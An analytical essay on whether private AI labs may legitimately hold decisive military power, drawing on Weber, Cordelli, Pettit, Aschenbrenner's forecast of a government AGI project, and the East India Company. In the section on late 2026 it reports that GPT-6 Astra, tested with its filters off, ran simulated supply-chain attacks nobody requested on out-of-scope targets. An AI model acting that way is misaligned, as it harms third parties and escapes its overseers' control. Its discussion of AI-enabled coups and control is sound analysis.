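# The legitimacy case against private companies holding decisive military power

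## The claim and the idea of a state monopoly on force

The legitimacy case against private control of advanced AI holds that a democratic state cannot let unelected companies control a technology that matters as much militarily as nuclear weapons. Its advocates direct it at frontier AI developers, or "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

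Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew on the claim in his 2024 forecast of a government AI project. Written out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Frontier AI will give whoever holds it decisive military power, meaning the ability to defeat or coerce any rival, the holder's own government included.
2. Only bodies that the public has authorized, and that answer to the public, may hold such power.
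3. Companies are not such bodies.
4. So companies may not hold such power.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects (4) has to reject one of the first three steps. But (4) is weaker than the conclusion people often want from it, which is that the state must own or run AI development. All (4) does is disqualify one class of holder. The state gets the job only with a further premise:

5. Nothing short of state ownership or operation will keep decisive military power out of companies' hands.

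Unlike premise (2), which is a moral principle, premise (5) is a prediction about institutions, and it could turn out to be false. A government might license and inspect the labs. It might leave the research private but take custody of finished models, roughly as the United States does with nuclear weapons, which private companies produce under state custody. Or it might forbid everyone to build the most dangerous systems. Any of these would satisfy (4) if it worked.

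Premise (2) also applies to governments. A secret program that answered to one president, and to no court or legislature, would fail its test for much the same reason a company does. People who reply that state control concentrates power dangerously doubt that actual states pass this test, while those who reply that private firms already answer to public law doubt (3).

### What "holding" a capability means

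Much of the trouble is that "hold" can mean at least five things: building a capability, owning it, physically having it, deciding on its use, or being able to refuse or disable it. The same party usually does the last four for most weapons, but different parties can do them for AI models.

| Question | A rifle the army has bought | A model on the lab's own servers | A model copied to government servers |
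|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | Company | Company | Company |
| Who owns it? | State | Company | Company, if it only licenses the copy |
| Who physically holds it? | State | Company | State |
| Who decides on its use? | State | State, within the company's terms | State, within the contract's terms |
| Who can refuse or disable it? | State | Company, at any moment | Company on paper, state in practice |

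Anyone with a copy of a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model. If the lab keeps the weights and lets the military send requests to the model, it can enforce its usage restrictions (contract terms or built-in limits that forbid certain uses) by switching the service off. A rifle maker has no comparable way to enforce restrictions on rifles it has already shipped.

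If "hold" means "build", (4) condemns every private shipyard and aircraft plant, a conclusion almost nobody accepts. If it means "decide on use", (4) is close to a platitude about democratic control of war. The hard case is a company that can refuse, and so has a veto over what its government does with the capability. This is much less power than having an army, because a veto lets the company frustrate a government but does not by itself let it attack anyone. Whether premise (2) forbids private vetoes depends on why one believes premise (2).

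### The monopoly on force, and how old it is

Discussions of private force usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he defined the state by its means rather than its purposes, because political associations have at some time taken on almost every task. He described a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". Other institutions and individuals, in his account, have a right to use force only as far as the state permits it.

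The state therefore monopolizes the right to permit force. A state that licenses bodyguards or buys its warships from private yards keeps its monopoly. It loses the monopoly when a company can use force whether or not the state permits it. The definition does not require a state to make its own weapons, let alone its own software.

Weber's definition is also descriptive, not moral, because he explains "legitimate" as "considered to be legitimate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) ties the descriptive sense of legitimacy to people's beliefs about political authority, and the normative sense to the justification of coercive power and the right to rule. Premise (2) relies on the normative sense. If a poll found that Americans trusted some lab with military power more than they trusted Congress, the lab would gain legitimacy in the descriptive sense, but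 premise (2) would be unaffected.

A later passage of the same lecture offers more support to the labs' critics. Weber argues that modern states arose when princes expropriated the private holders of power around them, who owned the means of war and administration in their own right. The feudal vassal brought his own equipment and provisions to war, so his lord's power rested on the vassal's personal loyalty. In a modern state no official owns the "war machines he controls", and Weber calls this separation essential to the concept of the state. A lab that keeps its weights and lets an army use them on conditions looks rather like the vassal, while a lab that hands over a copy looks like a cannon maker. Weber was describing the state's own staff, and he said that capitalist enterprises follow "quite different laws", so the parallel is limited. But it does explain why physical possession of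 the weights matters so much to people who don't care who trained the model.

Weber was writing about force inside a territory. The state monopoly on force abroad is more recent than one might expect. Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* follows mercenaries, pirates and trading companies across the six centuries before 1900, when nonstate violence "dominated the international system" (quoted in Al kassimi 2015). Drawing on the book, Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005) dates the end of that period to about 1900, while Posthegemony (2006) has nonstate violence dominant until at least the middle of the nineteenth century. Both agree that private violence was an accepted part of the international order, and Posthegemony adds that states often sanctioned it and gained from it. Thomson traces the eventual state monopoly to the rulers' own practices, as they competed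 to exploit violence abroad for wealth and power.

This history shows that a state can tolerate private force and still be a state. It is much weaker evidence against premise (2), because the abolition of slavery is about as recent and nobody counts that against it.

### Reasons for thinking that only public bodies may hold it

Premise (2) therefore needs a moral argument, and political philosophers have offered several. Chiara Cordelli, in *The Privatized State* (2020), bases hers on authorization. She starts from Kant, for whom a free person is independent of any other particular person's will. Without a state, each person's judgment about who owes what to whom is private and binds nobody. A strong and kindly warlord would not solve this problem, because his judgment is private too. Only an authority that acts in everyone's name, through democratic procedures, can settle people's rights.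 Cordelli argues that the problem returns when government hands its discretion to private firms. Maffettone, in a discussion also titled *The Privatized State*, quotes her as saying that rights become "systematically dependent on the merely unilateral will of private actors". Anna Stilz, reviewing the book, counts military defense among the services that governments now privatize.

Cordelli's main example is a welfare contractor called WorkOpts. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 recipients a year and place at least a tenth of them in jobs, and its parent company required an 8 percent profit. Caseworkers came to spend far less time on each recipient. The firm formally did what the government had asked, but Cordelli denies that it acted in the government's name, because the profit target shaped its decisions and the public had not authorized that as a reason for them. Her second argument,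 which fits AI better, is that a government that cannot perform a function will probably struggle to oversee the people who can. Its skilled staff leave for the private sector, those who stay lose practice, and eventually it has to contract out the monitoring too.

Alexander Volokh, a law professor, disagrees with nearly all of this in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026). He thinks the choice between public and private provision matters only for its results. He points out that performing a task and monitoring it are different skills, since a householder can tell whether the painters did a good job without being able to paint. If critics object that a private contractor lacks some public-law duty, the government can write that duty into the contract or impose it by statute. American courts already hold private prisons to the constitutional rules that bind public ones.

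His more damaging objection concerns the standard of comparison. Cordelli's legitimate democracy needs citizens and legislators who deliberate toward a shared will, with no permanent minorities. If actual democracies fall far short of this, then agencies and companies are both illegitimate, in different ways, and her theory does not help us choose between them. The review *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* argues that policymaking by the civil service faces much the same challenge that Cordelli raises against firms. Cordelli answers that legitimacy comes in degrees and that any developed liberal democracy can meet realistic benchmarks, such as low corruption. That seems fair, but it makes premise (2) a matter of degree, so a heavily regulated company might in principle be more legitimate than an unsupervised agency.

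Cordelli's argument also fits the labs poorly, because it concerns functions that the state had and gave away. The labs built their models as private ventures, and no government delegated anything to them. This difference also weakens Volokh's argument. He concedes that a contractor has no prior freedom in the state's own business, whereas regulating a fully private industry may reduce its members' freedom.

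Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, two legal scholars in Israel, make a narrower claim: some acts count as public only when public officials do them. *The Case Against Privatization* applies this claim to prisons and mercenaries. A mercenary may do exactly what the state orders, but on their view he is only conforming to the order. The state has not acted through him, so the fighting cannot achieve the purpose that justified it, which was to fight for the political community's good. *Inherently Public Goods* (2024) develops the idea into a general account of goods that private parties cannot provide even in principle. Israel's Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 2009, when it struck down a prison privatization law. It held that imprisonment by private firms, which act from economic motives, would violate inmates' human rights even if they were treated the same as in public prisons.

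In Dorfman and Harel's theory, officials are people who work within a community that works out together what the public interest requires and stays open to direction from politicians. Volokh replies that a contract can supply both conditions. He imagines a company called Rent-a-Bureaucrat that trains civil servants, takes a cut of their salaries and lends them to agencies with the single instruction to do whatever the agency tells them. They would meet every condition in the theory while the company's shareholders collected the profits. Dorfman and Harel themselves accept independent agencies that politicians cannot direct, such as election commissions. They try to distinguish these agencies from private contractors by saying that an official in such an agency has a mandate from the public, while a private agent has a right against it. Volokh calls the difference illusory, because a government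 can let a contract lapse but has to amend a statute to override an independent agency.

He is probably right about most contractors, but his answer assumes that somebody else can do the work. With only a handful of frontier labs, the government may find that nobody can. Dorfman and Harel's argument has a bigger problem because it is about who fights. The people who fill artillery shells do not wage the war in anyone's name, and the theory gives no reason to object to a company that builds a model and hands it over.

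The remaining ground is freedom from domination, which does not depend on delegation or fighting. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that a person suffers domination in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not the agent ever does. Interference covers removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening any of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to, so the worker speaks only by the employer's permission. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society. People should be secure enough in those choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

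On Pettit's account, if a lab's executives could coerce their fellow citizens, their decency, published principles and record of restraint would be irrelevant. But he objects to *unchecked* power, and changing who owns a lab is only one way to check it. Courts and statutes that could actually stop the lab would meet his objection even if it stayed private. The republican tradition also applies this objection to governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) distinguishes *dominium*, domination by private parties, from *imperium*, domination by the state. Nationalizing a lab without checking its power would replace the first with the second.

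The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Simpson's objection that the republican theory finds domination everywhere. The students in a lecture hall, for example, could always band together and drive out the professor. If the mere possibility of a hostile group amounts to domination, nobody is ever free of it, and there is little point in complaining about it. Republicans answer that a group can dominate only if it is already organized to act together or is about to be. Whether or not that reply rescues the theory in general, it doesn't help the labs, because a company is already organized to act together. Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit is answering, holds that people object to being set beneath another *person*, and that ranking an individual below a collective body is "a kind of category mistake". On his view, the complaint would have to be against a lab's executives,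 which is little help to the companies because the complaint can still be made against those individuals.

### Whether a model is force at all

Weber's definition concerns physical force, and a lab has no troops. By that definition, a company with a powerful model on its servers is no more a rival to the state than a chemical firm that knows how to make explosives. Pettit's account is stricter because it counts a credible threat as interference, and a company can make one without soldiers if the threatened party believes it.

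But Weber's lecture also contains a reason to take the labs seriously. He says a ruler needs the material implements of force and a staff that obeys, and that the staff has to be won over with pay, honor and some belief in the ruler's right to command. This has always limited private armies, because the people in them can refuse, desert or sell their services to someone else. Software that plans and carries out an operation removes much of the need for such people. To the extent that AI systems can do this, a lab that has the capability can command a force by deciding to run the program, but it faces the same limit as earlier private armies insofar as the systems still need crews, pilots and technicians.

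### The first premise in late 2026

The clearest evidence that they can do some of this comes from cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (September 2026) named its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the step above "High" on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. Axios (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI both graded the model and set the access rules. If the capability were decisive, premise (2) would reserve those decisions for a public body.

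The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (the filters that catch hacking requests) switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, one that reaches its victims through software they get from somebody else, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The test also supports Volokh's point about house painters, since the institute could measure a model it had not built, though presumably only because OpenAI cooperated.

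These capabilities are serious, and the jump between the two models is large, but they are still far from decisive. To coerce any rival, an attacker would have to do three things the British test did not measure: get through defended military networks, do damage faster than the victim could repair it, and survive the response from the victim's conventional and nuclear forces.

Premise (1) is about the future, though, and AI capability is growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the length of task leading models complete 80 percent of the time doubles every 4.2 months, on the measure used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Task length here means the time a skilled human would need. Nobody knows how many doublings separate today's models from decisive power, partly because defenders get better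 models too.

The British test complicates the whole argument. Nobody had asked Astra for those supply-chain attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of its task, so neither the company nor the state decided on the use of force in those runs. Transferring the weights from the company to the state would not, on its own, prevent the model from using force that nobody had asked for.

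## Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at 19 and later joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had accused him of leaking because he sent a planning document to three outside researchers. He said it also held a memo against him, in which he told board members how badly the company protected its models from foreign spies. Before the firing, a lawyer asked him, among other things, whether the government should take part in developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). The blogger Dubach (2026) writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that OpenAI has not commented publicly on the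 specifics.

In the same month, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. Its chapter on the state's role, *IV. The Project*, forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, followed by superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2030.

Aschenbrenner expected the project to be something like a joint venture between the labs, the large cloud computing firms and the government. The Pentagon would deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he didn't think the government would have to nationalize the companies. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

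He also expected the government to act late, as it had with the COVID-19 pandemic and the atomic bomb. In the pandemic, Congress went within weeks from near indifference to spending more than a tenth of GDP. Einstein wrote to the president about the bomb in 1939, but Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, American officials then ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only in December 1941. On this view, the absence of a project in 2024 meant very little. That is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test before its deadline.

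### Four arguments for one project

Aschenbrenner supports the project with arguments about espionage, safety, the race with China and legitimacy. He tends not to separate these arguments, though they concern different questions of control.

Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot protect its model weights from espionage by a determined Chinese intelligence service. Doing so would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of the data centers, much of which only a government can provide. He says this alone makes a government project necessary. But a lab could put its servers behind government guards and still make every decision about what to build and whom to serve. In the interview, the least he would accept was intelligence agencies running the labs' security, which is much less than a merger.

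Aschenbrenner argues on safety grounds that private labs are poorly placed to set the pace of AI development, because they are startups under commercial pressure and one that wanted to slow down would need its rivals to slow down too. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety measurements are ambiguous, just as intelligence reports say China has stolen the weights. He admits he isn't confident a government project would handle this competently, but he thinks startups would do worse.

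The argument from the race with China is mostly about who builds and pays for AI. The project would pool Western scientists and chips, pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster, and later enforce a nonproliferation regime. Patel answered that Americans want to beat China because they don't want a top-down authoritarian system to win. He asked what the point is if beating China means putting the most important technology under a top-down government.

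Only the legitimacy argument concerns who has the right to decide how the capability is used. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon, and that a chief executive who commanded it could plausibly overthrow the US government. He adds in a footnote that the executive would not need employees' cooperation, since AI would already be doing most of their work. He argues that society has decided that democratic governments control the military, so neither a chief executive nor a nonprofit board should have the equivalent of the nuclear button.

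Aschenbrenner responds to the worry that the government would then have too much power by arguing that it already has such power. The US military could kill almost every civilian in the country, but the constitution, the courts, and generals who refuse illegal orders restrain it. Nobody proposes to restrain it further by giving companies their own nuclear arsenals. He says the labs' internal checks, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested", referring to OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023.

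In another footnote, Aschenbrenner calls the government's possession of the biggest guns an enormous civilizational achievement. In the interview, he gave the example of the *Landfrieden* of the Holy Roman Empire, under which towns took their quarrels to court instead of fighting each other.

### What the legitimacy argument needs from the others

The remark about private arsenals is an effective objection to the idea that armed companies should balance the state. Patel came close to this position when he said cooperation and market incentives among several firms could keep a balance of power. Aschenbrenner replied that the cost of computing would leave at most two or three serious competitors, and that each would race to arm itself against the others.

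But the remark is not an argument against keeping the labs private and regulating them. Aschenbrenner's objection to that option is that regulation will be too slow. He thinks the critical year will resemble a war, with the situation changing every week, while safety standards take years to get through a bureaucracy. So his version of premise (5), the step from disqualifying companies to a government project, is a prediction about how fast AI will develop. He concedes that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly.

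Patel also asked him to suppose that China was not close behind. Aschenbrenner said that the United States would still have to keep superintelligence from Russia, Iran and North Korea. But he agreed that if AGI had emerged in 2005, when American power had no rival, the case for less government involvement would have been stronger. This concession is odd if legitimacy matters as much as the chapter suggests, because a chief executive able to overthrow the government would have had no more right to that power in 2005 than in 2027. He seems to favor government involvement mainly because of espionage and foreign rivalry.

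Aschenbrenner's plan is also less strict than the nuclear practice he appeals to. He says in a footnote that private companies help make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and that his version of the project is "unprecedentedly privatized, for the WMD reference class". If the companies in the joint venture kept the weights on their own servers, they would have custody of the finished weapon, and presumably the practical ability to switch it off. The government would then depend on contract terms for control, which is the situation he objects to.

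In this chapter, Aschenbrenner does not say who would give orders to whom. He asks what a "sane chain of command" would look like and remarks that almost nobody has worked on the question. In a footnote, he leaves it to the Progress Studies movement, whose members study how American research institutions became less effective. He does propose a few checks. Congress would control the money, and the Senate would confirm the project's key officials. Allies such as Britain would join a pact modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed not to use nuclear weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Such a pact would give a foreign government a veto over American use of the weapon, so Aschenbrenner evidently objects only to private vetoes.

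### A forecast that is also a recommendation

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". In one heading, he calls the project inevitable but leaves open whether it will be good.

The descriptive claim about legitimacy requires much less than the moral argument. Officials only have to believe that a company may not hold decisive military power, whether or not they are right. Aschenbrenner tells libertarians that even if they reject the principle, they should expect people in Washington to accept it. Patel had a little evidence for this. When he asked people in Washington who work on AI policy about nationalization, they told him that it was very hard to do and that the law limited what the government could take. But when he asked about superintelligence in particular, they guessed that it would be nationalized.

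The chapter also recommends the outcome. Aschenbrenner says several times that "we will need the government" and calls the project the only sane option. His advice to start early follows from the prediction, if an orderly takeover is better than a panicked one. The other statements don't follow from it, because a government might seize the labs for bad reasons or fail to act when it should.

Aschenbrenner did not always separate his prediction that a government project would happen from the claim that it should. The distinction matters because calling a project inevitable makes objections to it look pointless. He told Patel that he had very mixed feelings about whether a government project would be good, but when Patel pressed him on its dangers, he repeatedly asked what the alternative was. Dubach points out that Aschenbrenner also has money at stake, because he runs an investment fund and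 a national project would favor bets on rising prices for electricity and defense contractors.

### Do old institutions carry over to a new weapon?

Aschenbrenner calls his case for trusting the government "simply a Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who distrusted radical changes to established institutions. He argues that the American government's checks and balances deserve more trust than the labs' because the government's have survived more than two centuries of technological revolutions, while the labs' are new and have already failed once.

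But this record depends on presidents needing generals and many soldiers, which is why generals can refuse illegal orders. Superintelligence might remove that need. Aschenbrenner makes this point about companies, writing that a chief executive could stage a coup without his staff because AI would have replaced them. The same would be true of a president whose army consisted largely of AI systems. Patel argued similarly that a government without superintelligence would find it hard to subdue a population armed with rifles, as Vietnam and Afghanistan showed. Aschenbrenner replied that the government could use nuclear weapons on the whole country. But a ruler who wants to govern a country gains little by destroying it, and superintelligence might let him control it intact.

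His answer is to program the AI systems to follow the constitution, so that they refuse unlawful orders as generals do. This might work, but it would be a new safeguard, designed in a hurry and never tested in a crisis, and the Burkean argument is a reason to distrust safeguards of that kind. Developers would also have to be able to make a model obey such a rule, and the unrequested supply-chain attacks in the British government's test of Astra suggest that they can't yet do this reliably. And someone would have to check that the officials running the project had not changed the instructions.

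Aschenbrenner notes that neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. So while the atomic bomb was being developed, secrecy disabled some of the checks he wants to rely on. His remedy is Senate confirmation, which is a sensible change to the model he is copying, but Congress would need more than that to know what the new project was doing.

Patel also doubted the record of American institutions. He said they had almost broken several times and that dictatorship has been the usual condition of mankind, so one country's success is weaker evidence than it seems. Aschenbrenner answered that they had not broken the first time they were tested. That is true, though they went through a civil war within their first century, and one board crisis at one company isn't much evidence about private governance either.

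Dubach objects that Burke wanted institutions to change slowly, so a Burkean should prefer stronger governance inside the labs, several parallel efforts and gradual state involvement to a crash program under one command. I would not rely too heavily on what Burke himself would have said.

More importantly, the institutions with the long record include courts and legislatures, which already have authority over companies. Trust in them is at least as good a reason to let them govern the labs as to hand the labs to the executive branch.

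### Early replies

Some early critics of the essay accepted most of its claims about AI but denied that a Manhattan Project would follow. Armies depend completely on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, but the government took over none of these industries. It buys the general product on the open market and keeps secret only the last few steps that turn it into a weapon. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of the supply chain. If AI is a general input that becomes militarily useful only when combined with secret data and tools, the government can guard the data and tools and leave the labs alone.

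This is a good objection to the forecast, but its strength depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. The Astra test is some evidence against it, because the simulated attacks came from a general model with its filters off, not from a purpose-built cyberweapon. If the same is true of more dangerous capabilities, most of the work of building a weapon is already done in the general product, and guarding the final steps won't be enough.

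In *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I*, Bednar objects to the government holding this power. Writing from a "somewhat cypherpunk" point of view, he thinks the US military is a bad organization that can't even get its accounts right, and that labs could buy better security than the government would give them. The claim about security is doubtful, since a company can't buy the powers of an intelligence agency. It is harder to dismiss his remark that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets fairly well and built the bomb, which the government then dropped on thousands of civilians. An unbroken chain of command doesn't ensure good decisions, even though it settles who may make them.

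Patel preferred to wait. He regarded nationalization as irreversible, and thought it rash while nobody knew how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner said he didn't expect nationalization the next day either. He said the government would ideally act early enough to secure the labs, but he expected it to act rather late, as it had with COVID. By the end Patel said he was "somewhat on the way there", provided the evidence for a very fast takeoff arrived.

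### What other insiders wrote in 2024

Few of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues made the legitimacy argument. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's leadership on its readiness for AGI, left the company in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he was at least as blunt about the labs as Aschenbrenner, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He also observed that many of the important decisions were up to the people at the company rather than determined by regulation.

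He used this to argue for regulation, saying that a company's interests diverge from society's and that firms cut corners when they expect their rivals to. This argument is about incentives, so it would apply even to a company with every right to its technology. He listed nationalization only as one end of a range of options worth studying, and asked how to weigh the danger of concentrated power against the safety benefits of pooling talent. He also raised the idea of a multilateral veto over large uses of computing power. He rejected the race that Aschenbrenner took for granted, because he thought a zero-sum contest with autocracies would encourage corner-cutting and make an attack on Taiwan more likely.

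Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different argument about democracy and AI in the *Washington Post* that July. He called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and contrasted a democratic version with an authoritarian one (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists his four proposals: better security, more infrastructure, a trade policy for AI, and new models for global norms. He wanted the government and the companies to develop the security measures together, and said the measures should enable "our private sector to innovate" (quoted in Lockwood, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*). He told Axios (2024) that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

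In Altman's four proposals, "democratic" describes the countries that lead in AI. Aschenbrenner asked who inside a democratic country gives the orders, and the proposals would not change OpenAI's authority.

Another OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity, did appeal to legitimacy, but applied it to AI safety advocates. The employee argued that the AI safety movement tends to gather money, government influence and secrets, and that outsiders resist groups that do this whatever their motives. The employee advised informing the public and building mechanisms that keep power from concentrating. A government project run in secret by people from the labs would do badly on both counts.

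### The forecast's record so far

Dubach compared the essay with events up to May 21, 2026, in a post he updated that August. His count covers most of the essay's dated steps.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | When | What Dubach found |
|---|---|---|
| Models that beat PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | The top score he cites on a graduate-level science test rose from 60 to 94.3 percent |
| Companies worth $10 trillion | 2025–26 | Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion |
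| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026–27 | A November 2025 order used Manhattan Project language for AI-assisted science at national laboratories |
| Labs merge into a national effort | Late 2026 to 2028 | No merger |
| Congress appropriates trillions | By the time of the project | No such appropriation |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop AI | By the time of the project | No coalition, only separate deals |

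Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up well, but his political ones have held up badly. Dubach thinks this is because computing and energy follow fairly regular trends, while elections and coalitions don't. American policy has moved away from what Aschenbrenner wanted. He hoped to keep advanced AI from rivals and warned against building it in the Gulf. In 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a major export rule, authorized 70,000 advanced chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and announced that Nvidia could sell powerful chips to China if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

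Dubach is a little too harsh in scoring Aschenbrenner as having predicted full nationalization. The chapter describes something closer to defense contracting, which has grown. Anthropic, for example, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. But in arrangements like this the government is a customer, as it is for electricity, and has not merged with the companies.

The espionage argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. According to Dubach, the Chinese lab DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in January 2025 by using published research and reverse engineering, which guards around a data center would not have stopped. If competitors can catch up within months, the legitimacy argument is weaker too, because one chief executive is less likely ever to have the lead that a coup would require. However, a few months might be enough if progress becomes as fast as Aschenbrenner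 expects.

This does not yet refute the forecast, because the earliest date he gave for the project, late 2026, has only just arrived. He also said the trigger would be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system autonomously hacking critical systems, together with agreement among scientists and officials that superintelligence was near. The Astra results come fairly close to such a demonstration, although the attacks were simulated. If the leading labs are still separate private companies at the end of 2028 and the government only buys from them, his forecast of a government project will have been wrong, even if his technical forecasts were right.

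## The East India Company and its army

The East India Company is the best-known example of a private company with an army big enough to conquer countries. London merchants founded it to trade in spices, and by the middle of the nineteenth century it ruled most of India. Parliament took partial control of its government in 1773 but did not take full control until 1858. In the 85 years between, Britain tried several ways of controlling an armed company without owning it.

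### How a trading company came to govern

Elizabeth I's charter of 31 December 1600 gave the Company a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The historian William Dalrymple writes that this charter already authorized the Company to wage war (*How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, reprinted by DT Next from the *New York Times*). Charles II granted this power more clearly in 1661, when he let the Company make war and peace with non-Christian rulers.

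According to the National Army Museum, the Company's forces were a handful of guards at its trading posts until the 1740s, when they grew because the rivalry between Britain and France had spread to India. They defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 of the Company's troops beat nearly 40,000 enemy soldiers.

The next year, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's revenues in return for a tribute of £260,000 a year. The Company could now use taxes to pay soldiers and conquer more territory to tax. Much of its power to govern therefore came from a foreign ruler it had just defeated, rather than from the British state.

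Edmund Burke put the army's size at 60,000 men in 1783, and Dalrymple puts it at about 200,000 by 1803, roughly twice the size of the British Army. *Sahib*, a history of British soldiers in India, gives a figure of just under 200,000 Indians serving in 1837, while World History Encyclopedia says the total eventually passed 250,000. About 200,000 seems a safe estimate for the early nineteenth century. The comparison with the British Army depends more on the year, because Britain recruited heavily to fight Napoleon. But in 1833 the politician Thomas Babington Macaulay told the House of Commons that the Company still commanded a larger army than the one the British government managed directly.

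The Company's military power was decisive in India but not in Britain. The Company could never coerce its own government, which controlled the Royal Navy and could change the Company's charter by statute. The South African Military History Society notes that Britain also had a second army in India, the King's. The Crown lent some of its regiments to the Company.

### Why "private company" is a loose fit

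Macaulay said it was "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should have such functions. Philip Stern quotes the remark in *The Company-State* (2011) but argues that the Company was already a government well before it conquered Bengal, since it was collecting taxes, founding colonies, looking after public health and making war. Reviews in History describes his book as a challenge to the old idea that the Company became an imperial power hesitantly and almost without noticing.

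The English state was also less complete than it later became. *Empire Incorporated*, CBHA's review of Stern's later book, notes that the state and the chartered companies were developing at the same time. Janice Thomson describes a world where private violence was an ordinary part of international politics. In that world, a corporation with a fort was not usurping the state's authority. Raianu (2025) says Stern's earlier book ends in the early nineteenth century, when a centralizing national state replaced these layered, overlapping sovereignties.

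If Stern is right, Parliament created a monopoly on force abroad rather than recovering one that the Company had taken from it. The Company also had explicit public authority to use force, which today's labs lack. So the third step of the legitimacy argument, that companies are not bodies the public has authorized, is partly false of the Company. But nobody had asked the people it ruled for their consent, and for a long time nobody in London checked how it used its power.

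### Famine, bailout and the first intervention

Parliament began checking the Company after a famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770. The famine, which the Company's negligence made worse, killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, according to Dalrymple. By 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy. British public credit relied heavily on its shares, so in 1773 the government lent it £1.4 million instead of letting it fail. Parliament also let it ship its unsold tea directly to America, which led to the Boston Tea Party.

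Parliament made the Company accept the Regulating Act in exchange for the loan. The Act named a governor-general and four councilors to run Bengal and supervise the Company's other territories, and it set up a Crown court in Calcutta. The directors had to show ministers their correspondence from India about revenue, government and the army. But ministers could not order the directors to change a policy, and the Company kept its army.

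Burke opposed government control of the Company in 1773 as an attack on private property and chartered rights. He changed his mind over the next decade, during which he served on a parliamentary committee that investigated Bengal.

### Burke's argument from trust

Aschenbrenner described his case for trusting the government as Burkean. Burke discussed the East India Company, which had its own army, at length in a speech on 1 December 1783, printed in his *Miscellaneous Writings*. He was defending a bill by Charles James Fox, a secretary of state, that would have put the government of India under seven commissioners named by Parliament.

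The Company's defenders said the bill violated its chartered rights. Burke replied that there are two kinds of charter. Magna Carta restrains power and destroys monopoly, while the Company's charter creates both. He conceded that the Company had paid for its privileges, and that it had a legal right to its army, its revenue of £7 million a year and its authority over thirty million people. His argument went on from this concession:

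1. People are naturally equal, so all political power over others is artificial.
2. Such power must therefore serve the people subject to it, and whoever has it holds it in trust.
3. A trustee has to answer for how he uses his power, and loses it if he departs far enough from its purpose.
4. The Company got its trust from Parliament, so it must answer to Parliament.

Burke said Parliament had sold the Company "our authority, not our controul", because it had no right to sell its duties. He argued that taking the payment made Parliament more responsible for controlling the Company, since if it failed to do so, it would have sold the blood of millions for money.

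The fourth step is weaker than the others. Later in the speech, Burke says that Britain's title to everything it held in India came from the Mughal emperor's charter, which would make the emperor a source of the trust too. But Burke could drop the claim about where the Company's power came from and still argue that only Parliament could correct the abuse. That version also applies better to the labs, since no legislature gave them their models.

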